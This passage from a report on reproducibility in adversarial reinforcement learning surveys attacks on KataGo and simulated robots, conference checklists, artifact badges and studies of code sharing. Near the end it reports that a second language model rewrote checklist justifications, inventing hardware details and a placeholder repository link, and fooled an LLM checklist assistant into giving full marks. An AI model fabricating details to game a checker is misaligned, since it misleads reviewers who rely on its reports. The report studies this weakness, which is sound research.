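| Iterated training | Cyclic, ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
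| Iterated training | Cyclic, ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The cyclic attacks differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Humans can easily counter all the variants, but a network trained against one variant often fails against the next.

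The May 2024 network had trained against cyclic positions for longer than the December 2023 network, yet it lost more often. The two win rates come from different attackers, so they don't show that the extra training made the network weaker. The iterated training showed the same problem more clearly. The victims from rounds five, six and eight seemed robust because the attackers trained against them won few games. The ninth attacker then beat all the earlier victims, even when those victims searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the other attackers had got stuck during training. They could check this only because they had kept the victim from every round.

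Win rates should also be reported with the number of visits the victim used in its search. The introduction to their paper gives a 90% win rate for an attack on the iterated defence without the number of visits, while the results table lists 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The iterated defence therefore gave some protection to a victim that searched deeply. It also weakened the program's normal play, since the original KataGo beat the defended version in 66% of games.

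Most of the 467% figure for the vision transformer is compute used to train the original attacker, which Tseng and colleagues took as their starting point. The further training took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the victim. The transformer was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack, so convolutional networks cannot be the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, but they did not test a Go program trained in another way.

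*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines both designs. Tseng and colleagues report that it handles a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but is still vulnerable. A fixed set of positions is an easier test than a new attacker.

### Low scores that prove little

Research since 2024 has extended these attacks to cooperative games, where a low score is harder to interpret. In one experiment in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), two players earn rewards by collecting coins together. The standard attack reduced every victim's reward to zero because the attacker collected no coins. A more informative method requires the attacker to play in a way that makes sense with at least one possible partner. In another task, an attacker constrained this way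 revealed that the victim relied on both players moving clockwise around each other. The pair's reward was 4.6, compared with 240 when the victim played with a copy of itself.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises a similar objection to an earlier attack that took over one member of a team. The team may have failed only because it lost a useful member. Making one member act at random already raised the failure rate sharply. Experiments with such attacks therefore need a randomly acting teammate as a control, much as Gleave and colleagues used random opponents. Without that control, released code would reproduce the low score but not show what caused it.

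### Which artifact allowed which check

| Released artifact | Check |
|---|---|
| Weights of the simulated robots | Another team trained new attackers against the same victims |
| Code of Gleave and colleagues | The reimplementers traced the masking disagreement to a detail missing from the paper |
| KataGo's weights and checkpoints | Researchers attacked each repaired version |
| Game records | Pelrine learned the strategy, and readers can inspect the blunders |
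| A public bot running the attacker | Ordinary players confirmed that the attacker is weak |

Much of the evidence comes from overlapping teams, since Adam Gleave co-wrote the robot study, the population defence and both KataGo papers. The most independent confirmations came from Wu and from Go players, who could run KataGo without special permission and made the result credible without an official badge.

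The KataGo claims are easy to check because they concern particular files. *Adversarial policies in Go* gives the full name of the December 2023 network, and the file can be downloaded, so a second team can be sure it has the right victim network. If the team also has the attacker, a hundred games are enough to tell a 91% win rate from 50%.

Claims about a training method are harder to check than claims about a single agent. Bansal and others released only one runner for You Shall Not Pass. Although the attack beat that runner, up to 95% of runners trained the same way could still resist it, at 95% confidence. The mixed results in Laser Tag show that this concern is realistic.

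Training a batch of KataGo victims is impractical, because the 2022 network took about 21,700 GPU-days and five fresh runs would take around 300 GPU-years. The evidence about Go programs in general comes from a handful of separately trained ones, including the vision transformer. They all lost at least some games to the same kind of attack, so the weakness is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the programs differ in too many ways to estimate what share of future ones would be vulnerable.

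### Does publishing attacks help misuse?

The argument against publishing an attack is that other people can copy it. Pelrine learned this one from game records alone, and players later used it against FineArt, whose code is not public. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that someone could develop an attack on an open program and then use it against a closed one.

Releasing the victim's weights can also speed up an attack. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman trained attackers against 20 agents in a simulated football game. The best attackers, which could read the victim's internal activations, did as well after 5 million steps as ordinary attackers did after 50 million.

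An attacker's weights are also useful, because anyone who has them could adapt the attacker instead of training a new one from scratch. Tseng and colleagues adapted the attacker trained against the May 2023 KataGo to the May 2024 version in about 290 GPU-days, compared with almost 3,400 for its earlier training.

Casper and colleagues reply that developers are the people most likely to have full access to a safety-critical system, and that they can use attacks to find and fix its flaws. KataGo's history supports this in part. Go players had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the cyclic weakness. Wang's team gave Wu game records for training, and in February 2024 he added positions from two of the newer attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes few resources compared with finding the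 attack.

The reply is weaker when developers cannot retrain quickly, or when the next variant of an attack is also easy to find, as it was in Go. Losing a board game does little harm, but the same kind of flaw in a trading system or a car could cause serious harm. In such cases, researchers could give developers the attack before publishing it, so that there is time to prepare a fix. Outsiders would then have to wait to check the result, and they would still need the unrepaired checkpoint.

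## What do checklists and artifact reviews ask for, and what do they miss?

David Wu chose to release KataGo's networks, and nobody else could have attacked each repaired version without them. Conferences try to make such releases depend less on goodwill. Machine-learning conferences ask authors to fill in a checklist about their own paper. At security conferences, a committee downloads the authors' material and runs it if the authors wish.

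### The NeurIPS checklist

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS started a reproducibility programme in 2019 with a code-submission policy, a community challenge to reproduce papers, and a checklist that authors completed at submission. In 2020 it added a compulsory statement on the wider effects of the research. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), that year's program chairs, describe how they combined these into one list. They borrowed ideas and some exact wording from earlier documents, including the machine-learning reproducibility checklist. They also wanted to place "minimal burden on authors", which helps explain why the questions are so general.

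NeurIPS includes the current version in its 2026 paper template. It has 16 questions, and five of them deal directly with experiments:

| Item | Question, in brief | What the guidelines add |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Reproducibility | Does the paper give all the information needed to reproduce its main results? | Releasing code is one way to do this. Detailed instructions, access to a hosted model or a released checkpoint are others. |
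| 5. Code and data | Are the code and data open, with sufficient instructions? | Authors should give the exact command and software environment, include scripts for the baselines, and say which experiments the scripts leave out. |
| 6. Settings | Does the paper specify the training and test details, including the hyperparameters and how the authors chose them? | The full details can go in an appendix or in the code. |
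| 7. Error bars | Does the paper report suitable error bars, or other information about statistical significance? | Authors should say what varies between the measurements, and whether the bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. |
| 8. Compute | Does the paper say what computing resources each experiment needs? | Authors should give the time per run and the total, and disclose whether preliminary or failed experiments used more. |

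Items 1 and 12 also matter for robustness papers. Item 1 covers whether the claims match the results, including how far the results should generalise, so an author who tested one checkpoint should not claim to have broken a training method. Item 12 is mainly about licences, but under it authors should also state the version of any existing code they use. That should cover the simulator.

Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add one or two sentences of justification. NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but a "No" is generally not a ground for rejection. The template's example of an acceptable "No" is leaving out error bars because they would take too much computation, the reason *The Cost of Mismatch* gave for omitting them. For item 4, however, the guidelines warn that reviewers will not look kindly on a "No". Reviewers cannot reject a paper just for not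 including code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark.

Authors answer every checklist question themselves. The template tells them that reviewers will use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but the handbook from NeurIPS (2026) only invites reviewers to use it as a tool. The handbook also says that reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, which usually contains the code and many of the settings. A false "Yes" can therefore get through review, although NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper, so later readers can object.

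NeurIPS's advice on trained weights is less specific than it used to be. An earlier NeurIPS code policy listed five things to release: the software dependencies, the training code, the evaluation code, the main table or figure with instructions for producing it, and a pre-trained model. The current guidelines name training code, evaluation code and dependencies, followed by "etc." and a link to a longer guide. The NeurIPS code of ethics does mention weights, as one example of the information outsiders need to examine a released artifact.

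### Badges and the committees that award them

ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* describes three kinds of badge, which a paper can earn independently. Many computer-science conferences use these badges or close variants.

- An *Available* badge means that the artifacts are in a public archive.
- An *Evaluated* badge comes in two levels, Functional and Reusable. In the wording that sysartifacts' *Badges* gives for the Functional level, reviewers must find the artifacts "documented, consistent, complete, exercisable".
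- A *Validated* badge means that another team obtained the main results. It is called Reproduced if that team used the authors' artifacts and Replicated if it built its own.

USENIX Security, a leading security conference, awards Available, Functional and Reproduced badges. According to USENIX Security's *Badges*, the Available badge requires only permanent public access, so a program that crashes on launch could earn it. For the Reproduced badge, the committee must obtain results that support the paper's main claims "within an allowed tolerance". There is no Replicated badge, so the evaluators never need to write their own version of the method.

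The rules of USENIX for 2026 make the availability check compulsory and the other two optional. In the first of that year's two rounds, a paper went through the following steps:

1. The authors submitted the paper with an anonymous link to the artifacts, and added a discussion of what they would make public. Authors who could not share something had to justify this, and the reviewers could overrule them.
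2. The conference announced its decisions on 4 December 2025. Authors of most accepted papers then had one week to put the artifacts in a permanent archive such as Zenodo. A GitHub page or a personal website did not qualify.
3. The artifact evaluation committee checked that everything promised was there and matched the original submission. The decision came on 13 January 2026, and the final paper was due two days later. If the artifacts failed this check, the conference withdrew its acceptance.
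4. Authors who wanted a further badge submitted again by 29 January. They had to add an appendix, with a recommended limit of three pages, that lists the hardware and software, the paper's main claims, and how to reproduce each claim.
5. At least two committee members read the paper and tried the artifact. From 6 February to 4 March they could send questions and error reports to the authors, who did not know their names. USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* tell authors to improve the artifact during this period.
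6. The committee announced the badges on 11 March. The authors had another week to finish the appendix and archive the final version.

The final paper was due almost two months before the committee decided whether its results were reproducible. If the results failed at that stage, the authors did not get a badge for them, but the paper was still published.

When authors help during the review, reviewers can get past problems such as a missing library, which have no bearing on whether a defence works. According to secartifacts, a website that supports artifact reviews at security conferences, artifacts sometimes miss badges for reasons of this kind, such as never having run on a clean machine. But if authors exchanged messages with reviewers for four weeks before the badge was awarded, later readers can't tell from the badge how easily the code runs without that help. USC Information Sciences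 Institute's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* reports that artifacts with the Reproduced badge can still cause later researchers trouble.

secartifacts' *Results* for USENIX Security 2026 listed 149 artifacts in June of that year. All had the Available badge, 51 were also Functional and 44 were Reproduced. The list does not distinguish papers that failed the optional review from those whose authors never applied for it. At NDSS 2026, another security conference, secartifacts' *Results* give 112 available, 97 functional and 70 reproduced out of 114 evaluated artifacts. The higher share is no sign that NDSS papers are more reproducible, because the two lists count different groups of papers.

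Conferences are still changing their artifact rules. For 2027, USENIX requires every submission to include an appendix on open science, and authors can't change their artifacts more than three days after the deadline. USENIX will also stop accepting replication papers. IEEE S&P, another large security conference, is keeping its entire artifact evaluation optional in 2027.

Most papers on attacking learned policies never go through an artifact review, because they appear at machine-learning conferences. USENIX warns authors that it may reject machine-learning papers without a full review if they aren't relevant to systems security.

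### What evaluators ran for one robust-RL defence

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (USENIX Security 2025) is an exception and has a published artifact appendix. The paper proposes a training method to give agents better certificates, which are proven minimum returns under attack. The appendix lists two claims: CAMP agents have better certificates than agents trained with two simpler methods, and they keep a higher return under actual attacks.

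Evaluators test both claims with four scripts on CartPole, a simple task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright:

1. The first script trains one agent with each of the three methods, at a single noise level (σ = 0.2).
2. The second runs each agent for 10,000 episodes and computes its certificate. Together with the training, this takes about two and a half hours.
3. The third attacks the CAMP agent and one of the other two with projected gradient descent, at several perturbation budgets.
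4. The fourth does the same with Auto-PGD, a version of that attack which sets its own step size. The two attacks take about two hours in total.

The evaluators train the agents themselves instead of replaying the authors' files, which makes this a better test than it may seem. If the method worked only for one lucky checkpoint, it would probably fail on the new agents.

The test is also narrow. The paper covers several environments and noise levels, but the test uses only one setting, which the appendix says is among those where CAMP improves the results most. To save time, the scripts average the return under attack over 100 episodes instead of the paper's 1,000, which makes the standard error about three times as large. Both attacks use gradients. The evaluators never train an attacker by reinforcement learning, although such attackers have often found weaknesses that gradient attacks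 missed.

Each method gets only one training run. The authors warn in the appendix that training is "highly unstable" and that the quality of the agents may depend on the GPU, so they offered the evaluators rented machines with a particular GPU model. This makes the check more likely to succeed but less informative for a team with different hardware. If the committee found CAMP ahead, it would have confirmed the direction of the effect in one environment, which fits the badge's definition, without measuring how often CAMP comes out ahead over many seeds.

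Small tests of this kind are hard to avoid. SC25, a supercomputing conference, allots eight hours to review each artifact, but the full attack that Andam and colleagues ran against one method in one environment would take about 22 hours on a 64-core machine.

### An imaginary paper that passes

Suppose a team invents a new learned observation attack and tests it on Walker2d. The team trains 12 victims with an existing defence and keeps the one with the highest return when not attacked, which is 4,400. It trains 80 attackers with the new method, using different learning rates and seeds, and the best lowers the victim's return to 1,200. For comparison, it trains five SA-RL attackers, and the best lowers the return to 2,600. The team concludes in its paper that the new attack is much stronger than SA-RL.

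The team could fill in the checklist like this:

| Item | Answer and justification | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Reproducibility | Yes. The paper gives the algorithm in full, with pseudocode. | That the team trained 12 victims, and how it chose one |
| 5. Code and data | Yes. The code trains a victim and an attacker with one command. | The weights of the victim in the table, and the averages and standard deviations that scale its readings |
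| 6. Settings | Yes. An appendix lists the final settings, which the team chose by grid search. | The grid, and that the new attack had 80 tries while SA-RL had five |
| 7. Error bars | Yes. They show the standard deviation over 50 episodes. | How much the result varies between victims and between attackers |
| 8. Compute | Yes. A victim takes three CPU-hours, an attacker half an hour, and the whole project took 79. | How the team divided the 79 hours |
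| 13. New assets | Yes. A readme file documents the released code. | Anything about the victims and attackers that the team did not release |

A reviewer could accept all of these answers. Item 13, in the last row, covers only the datasets, code and models that authors release, so the team has to document its code but not the victims it keeps private. Readers can't infer the size of the search from the 79-hour total in item 8, which would fit either 12 victims and 85 attackers or one victim and about 150 attackers.

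On a strict reading, the checklist does not permit these omissions, because item 4 covers "all the information needed to reproduce" the main results, and that includes the number of attackers and the rule for choosing the victim. Item 6 covers how authors chose their hyperparameters, but "grid search" is a truthful answer, and nothing in the guidelines would remind an author or a reviewer to check that the attacker is described as fully as the victim. The checklist has to serve the whole conference, and most machine learning work has only one model to describe.

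Now a second team runs the released command. It gets a new victim and one attacker, and the return under attack is 3,100. The new victim may be more robust than the old one. The attacker may have trained badly, as most of the original 80 may have done. The new victim's readings may have a different spread, so the same ε allows shifts of a different physical size. The second team can't tell which of these explains the result, and the first team can reply that the second must have made a mistake.

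The uneven search alone could explain the paper's conclusion. Suppose the two attacks are equally good, and one attacker in 20 trains well enough to bring the victim down to 1,200. With 80 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%. With five, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The new attack would then usually look stronger only because the team tried it more often.

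An artifact review might not reveal this either. IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process* says that evaluators use the authors' instructions as their guide. If the instructions are to load the chosen victim and replay the best attacker of each kind, the evaluators will measure about 1,200 and 2,600. Both numbers match the paper, so the committee could award the Reproduced badge to an unfair comparison. The review would still help, because the victim and the attackers would now be public, and anyone could train another 75 SA-RL attackers against the same victim.

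The imaginary team could have avoided most of the trouble without any change to the checklist. Under item 7 it could have written: "The standard deviation is over 50 episodes for one victim, which we chose from 12 by its unattacked return. We report the best of 80 attackers for our method and the best of 5 for SA-RL." A reviewer who read this would have asked for more SA-RL attackers.

### What partial releases leave out

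Releases often contain only half of what another team needs. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024) shared trained weights and an evaluation script for *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, but not the training code. Other researchers can re-evaluate those agents and test them in new ways. But to find out whether the method usually produces agents that good, they would have to write the training code themselves, and a disappointing result could then be due to their implementation.

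The public archive of *CAMP in the Odyssey* holds a single 82-kilobyte file, described as the paper's source code. The description mentions no trained agents. Anyone can train new CAMP agents, but a certificate applies only to the checkpoint it was computed for, so a team that finds a lower certified return on its own agent has not contradicted the published result.

### What an attack or defence paper should release

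The following list is for observation attacks on simulated robots, with additions for other cases at the end.

1. *The weights of every victim in the results table*, each with a full file name or checksum. Other teams can then be sure that they are attacking the same agent. If the paper makes a claim about a training method, the release should include the whole batch, with the agents that trained badly, so that others can check whether the reported agent is typical.
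2. *Each victim's normalisation statistics*, fixed at their final values, and a sentence on whether ε applies to raw or normalised readings. For Walker2d the statistics are only 34 numbers, an average and a standard deviation for each of the 17 readings. Without them the network receives inputs on the wrong scale and may fall over without any attack.
3. *The rule for choosing the reported agent*, the number of agents trained, and the scores of the others. Readers need this to avoid comparing one paper's best agent with another paper's median.
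4. *The strongest attacker found against each victim.* Replaying it takes minutes and tests the published score directly, which retraining does not.
5. *A table of every attacker tried*, with its settings, its seed and the victim's return, for the baselines as well as the new method. Readers can then compare the effort behind each number. They can also plot the lowest return against the number of attackers. If the curve is still falling at the end of the search, a longer search would probably have found a stronger attack.
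6. *The training code for victims and attackers*, with the exact command and all settings for each environment. A team needs these to train a fresh batch and test the claim about the method.
7. *The evaluation script.* It settles details that papers often leave out, such as whether the victim samples its actions or takes the average one, and how the program keeps a perturbation within the budget.
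8. *The return of every test episode*, including a fresh set for the attacker that produced the lowest score. Other researchers can then compute a mean where the paper gave an interquartile mean, count the falls, and see whether the lowest score was partly luck.
9. *The versions of the simulator, the environment and the main libraries*, preferably in a container that others can run. A different version can change the robot itself.
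10. *A precise statement of what the attacker may do.* It should say whether the budget applies to each step or to the whole episode, and whether the attacker can read the victim's weights or only watch it act. Otherwise nobody can say which new attack would refute the claim.
11. *The computing time, divided* between the victims, the new method's attackers and the baselines' attackers. An uneven search is then easy to spot.

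A paper on adversarial policies should also include complete game records, the rule for counting draws, and the amount of search the victim used, because win rates depend on the draw rule and the search. A paper that reports robustness certificates should also include the noise level, the number of test episodes, and the confidence level, since another team can't recompute the certificates without them.

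File size is rarely an obstacle to sharing policies for robots like these. A Walker2d policy with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 5,700 weights and takes up 23 kilobytes, so a batch of 21 victims takes up half a megabyte. All 2,328 attackers in Andam and colleagues' protocol would take up about 60 megabytes if their networks were of similar size, and the returns from 1,000 episodes for each would add less than 10 megabytes. The total would fit within NeurIPS's 100-megabyte limit for supplementary files. Go networks are much larger and need a separate archive.

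The files should be in an archive that keeps old versions, and the paper should name the version it used. Otherwise a later fix to the code can change the results without readers noticing. If an attack could do serious damage, authors can withhold part of the release. USENIX accepts adversarial risk as a reason to withhold files, and recommends archives that store a sensitive file permanently but give access only on request. That is better than leaving the file out, because a researcher with a good reason can still check the claim years later.

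A team that can't release everything should first release the victims, their normalisation statistics and the strongest attackers. Other researchers can rewrite missing code from a good description, but they can rarely recreate a particular set of weights.

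## Do checklists and released code make results easier to reproduce?

Released code usually helps another team rerun an experiment, although much of it fails to run. The evidence that checklists help is weaker, because most studies have measured what authors report rather than whether others can reproduce the results. These studies cover machine learning, computer security and related fields broadly, so their numbers apply only indirectly to attacks on learned policies.

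### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

As part of its 2019 reproducibility programme, NeurIPS expected but did not require code with accepted papers that presented a new algorithm. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that 40% of the 6,743 submissions included code, as did 74.4% of accepted papers by the final deadline. A year earlier, when NeurIPS only allowed code, less than 50% of accepted papers had included it by the final deadline.

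The new policy probably contributed to this rise, but there was no comparison group. Code sharing was already becoming more common, and ICML, another large conference with its own policy of encouraging it, reached 67% in the same year.

Some of the checklist answers look doubtful. At least one reviewer confirmed that code was provided for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it. For 36% of papers, authors answered that error bars did not apply to their results, yet only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory.

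In a survey after the reviews, reviewers reported in 5,298 responses that code was available, in 2,255 that they had looked at it, and in 1,315 that it had helped. The code was therefore useful in about a quarter of the cases where reviewers had it. Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Reviewers were not asked whether anyone had run the code or found an error in it. Pineau and colleagues write that they "do not have concluding evidence" that the programme improved the papers.

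### Why good answers go with good outcomes

For many questions on the 2019 checklist, NeurIPS accepted papers at a higher rate when their authors had answered "Yes". Reviewers also gave higher scores to submissions with code. Pineau and colleagues warn that other factors, such as a paper's topic, could explain the pattern.

Suppose, for example, that 500 careful teams and 500 hurried teams each submit a paper, and that 80% of the careful teams and 20% of the hurried teams release code. The conference accepts 30% of the careful teams' papers and 10% of the hurried teams' papers, and reviewers never look at the code.

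- With code, there are 400 careful and 100 hurried papers. The conference accepts 120 + 10 = 130 of these 500, or 26%.
- Without code, there are 100 careful and 400 hurried papers. It accepts 30 + 40 = 70 of these 500, or 14%.

Papers with code do almost twice as well, although the code had no effect on any decision. Carefulness is a *confounder*, meaning that it influences both whether code is released and the outcome. The same problem arises when the outcome is successful reproduction, since careful teams may both answer "Yes" more often and produce results that hold up.

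Reviewers who found the checklist useful gave higher scores. The checklist may have led to those scores, or reviewers who already liked a paper may have viewed its checklist more kindly. A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Organisers would give the checklist to some authors and not to others, and independent teams would then try to reproduce papers from both groups.

### Documentation scores

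In 2018 Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo surveyed 400 papers from two AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, to see how well authors documented their experiments. According to Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, no paper documented every variable needed to reproduce the work, and papers typically documented only 20% to 30% of them.

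Other researchers have cited Gundersen and Kjensmo's survey as showing that 26% of AI research is reproducible. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) objects that the survey defined reproducibility by the presence of documentation, without testing whether the documentation helped anyone obtain the results.

A paper can also satisfy most items on a checklist and still lack material needed to reproduce its results. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues, 2026) applied a checklist to 168 conference papers on evolutionary algorithms, which search for good solutions through random variation and selection. On average, the papers satisfied 62% of the applicable items, but only three provided enough material to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the authors. Random seeds and artifacts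 were among the items most often missing. Scores did not change significantly between 2016 and 2025, a period in which many conferences introduced checklists and badges.

### Replication without the authors' code

Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 machine-learning papers without looking at their authors' code. He counted a paper as replicated if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, allowing for some differences in the numbers. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

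He then compared 26 features of the papers with the outcomes. Papers that specified their hyperparameters were easier to replicate, but stating the exact computing hardware made no significant difference. Both items are on the NeurIPS checklist. Readability had the strongest relationship with success. However, Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before completing a full implementation, so it partly measures the outcome itself. He never replicated a paper that needed a computing cluster, even though he had access to one.

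Papers with released code were not significantly easier to replicate (p = 0.213). Raff deliberately avoided using that code, so this result doesn't measure how much code helps someone who runs it. It suggests only that authors who release code don't write much clearer papers than those who don't. Even that is uncertain, because he excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he managed to replicate it. If he sometimes looked at the code after getting stuck, the exclusions removed likely failures from the group with code.

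Authors' replies had a much closer connection with success. Raff wrote to the authors of 50 papers:

| Authors' response | Papers | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Replied | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| Did not reply | 24 | 1 (4%) |

Raff's totals imply that he also replicated 139 of the other 205 papers, or 68%. The 50 papers he wrote to authors about were therefore probably harder to replicate than average, which fits his account that he wrote when details were missing. A reply could supply those details, but Pineau and colleagues point out that authors who trusted their own results may have been more willing to answer. Raff also says a reply may have motivated him to keep trying.

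One person made all 255 attempts, so they depended on his skills and interests. Many came from his work on a software library, and some of the methods were well known and already explained in lecture notes and elsewhere. Another researcher might have succeeded with a different set of papers.

### What shared code adds

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) chose 30 highly cited AI articles, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They set aside eight that needed data or hardware they could not get, including the one on the Go program AlphaGo. They spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22, using the original code where they could find it and without contacting the authors.

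| What the authors shared | Articles | All completed experiments matched | Some matched | None matched | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team thus had at least partial success with 86% of the articles that shared code and data, against 33% of those that shared only data. The samples are small, and Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance.

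The definition of success also matters, because it covers only the experiments that the team completed. For one article with shared code, the team completed one of ten experiments and got a result consistent with the original, so the article counts as a full success. If each experiment counts separately, the team matched the original results in 20 of 90 experiments with shared code (22%) and 41 of 255 without it (16%). One article supplied 34 of those 41 matches, so this comparison is fragile too. Shared code helped the team get at least one matching result from an article, but there is little evidence that it helped them reproduce whole articles.

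Gundersen and colleagues also concluded that badly documented or incomplete code hardly matters, as long as authors share it. Their evidence is weak. They found four articles whose code did not specify random seeds, and reproduced all four at least in part. But they could find this fault only in articles with shared code, which had a high success rate anyway. The comparison does not show whether better code would have helped more.

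Problems with data were a clearer sign that reproduction would fail. For five articles, the dataset available online differed from the one in the paper, and the team reproduced none of the five. In reinforcement learning, using the wrong version of an environment could make results similarly hard to reproduce.

### How much released code runs

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues examined 744 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They spent less time on each paper than Raff and Gundersen's team, which worked for days or even years on a single one. 60% of the papers came without code. The team tried to run the available artifacts, allowing each at most one hour of setup and debugging and ten hours of training, and 56% of them did not run at all. That leaves working code for about 18% of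 the papers. An artifact that fails within an hour may still be correct, but few later researchers will spend longer trying to run it.

The share of papers with code did not change significantly after 2020, when USENIX Security became the first of the four conferences to add an artifact evaluation committee. The other three had no committee in the years studied, so a comparison across all four could easily miss an effect at USENIX Security. Artifacts that a committee had evaluated ran more often than others. Keita and Homan misreport this finding, writing that the committees improved neither the availability of artifacts nor how well they worked.

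*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, a 2025 follow-up by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, used a better design, comparing two conferences that had run committees since 2017, ACSAC and WiSec, with two that had none. Of 2,009 papers, 29% had artifacts, and 35% of those artifacts ran. Only 3.9% of all papers had an artifact that produced results within 10% of the published ones. More than 90% of ACSAC's artifacts went through its committee, and these were more likely to run. WiSec's artifacts did about as well as those from the conferences without committees.

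A committee therefore seems to help only if most authors take part. Even the ACSAC result has two explanations. Authors with working code are more likely to apply, and committee members also help them fix problems. Either way, readers can expect an artifact that has passed review to be more likely to work, but an organiser would need to separate the two effects to know what a compulsory review would achieve.

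People can also fail to run code that works. In *From Guidelines to Practice*, Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026) observed 47 sessions in which people tried to run methods from computational social science. The team had checked beforehand that every method worked. In 18 sessions people used the original documentation, in 19 they used documentation improved with a checklist, and in ten they also had a ready-made software environment. Better documentation reduced errors caused by the repositories, and the group with the ready-made environment had the highest success rate and the shortest times. The groups used different repositories, so this was not a full randomised trial, but the results still support the advice to release software in a container.

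### Is code sharing declining?

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, used a language model to find and inspect the repositories of papers accepted at five large conferences from 2021 to 2025. They report a marked decline in code sharing at all five in 2025. Their counts for the three machine-learning conferences give a more mixed picture:

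| Conference | Any code, 2024 → 2025 | Training code | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 53% → 53% | 49% → 47% | 22% → 23% |
| ICML | 44% → 44% | 41% → 39% | 16% → 16% |
| NeurIPS | 51% → 49% | 47% → 36% | 21% → 17% |

The share with training code fell at all three, but only NeurIPS had a large drop. Part of that drop may come from how the share was measured. For NeurIPS 2025, the program failed to download 41% of the repositories that the language model had identified, up from 25% the year before. Some of those links did not lead to code, and the newest papers had had the least time for late releases. These figures are also not comparable with the 74.4% from 2019, which counts papers whose authors provided code or a link, while these count repositories that a program could open and inspect.

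The low share of papers with trained weights is a particular problem for research on attacks, where other teams need the original victim.

### A language model that checks the checklist

Organisers could try to improve checklist answers by having a program compare them with the paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested this with volunteers before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline. An assistant based on the language model GPT-4 read each paper with the authors' answers and justifications, then suggested improvements in comments that only the authors saw.

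The assistant received 234 submissions. Of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using it, about 70% found it useful and about the same share planned changes. Most participants skipped the second survey, so these figures may not represent all of them. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about excessive strictness. The assistant suggested improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions for every paper, so its ratings did little to separate good papers from bad ones.

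The changes authors made are more informative than whether they liked the tool. In the 40 cases where authors submitted the same paper twice, they changed at least one justification in 39 and at least one answer in 22. When authors rewrote a justification, they more than doubled its length over half the time. In the survey, 14 authors said they would improve their justifications, but only six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. A longer justification can direct readers to the right page, but it doesn't change the experiment.

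Goldberg and colleagues then tested how easily someone could fool the assistant. They had a second language model rewrite the justifications in up to three rounds, using the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The assistant gave full marks to a description of the hardware that the second model had invented in one case and a placeholder link to a code repository that it had invented in another, and an author could do the same by hand.

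The assistant never opened links, so a tool that did could catch the false repository. Da Ros and colleagues built one that downloads the code and tries to run it for five minutes. Its answers agreed substantially with human assessments (Cohen's κ = 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But even an expert can't establish from reading a paper and its code that the code produced the published number.

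### Two proposals for checking results

Keita and Homan want conferences to close that gap. In their words, a checklist "verifies intention, not execution": an author who invented the results can answer "Yes" to every question. They propose *experiment nonrepudiation*, a record that ties a reported number to a particular run and that the author cannot later alter or deny. Their own tool, K-Veritas, works as follows:

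1. The author puts a short command in front of the usual training command.
2. While the program runs, the tool records its printed output and its use of the processor and memory. It also computes a hash of each code file, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file.
3. At the end, the tool computes one hash of the whole record and sends it to an independent server. The code and data stay on the author's machine.
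4. The server signs the hash with a key that the author never has.
5. Anyone can later check the signature. If the author has changed a single character of the record, the check fails.

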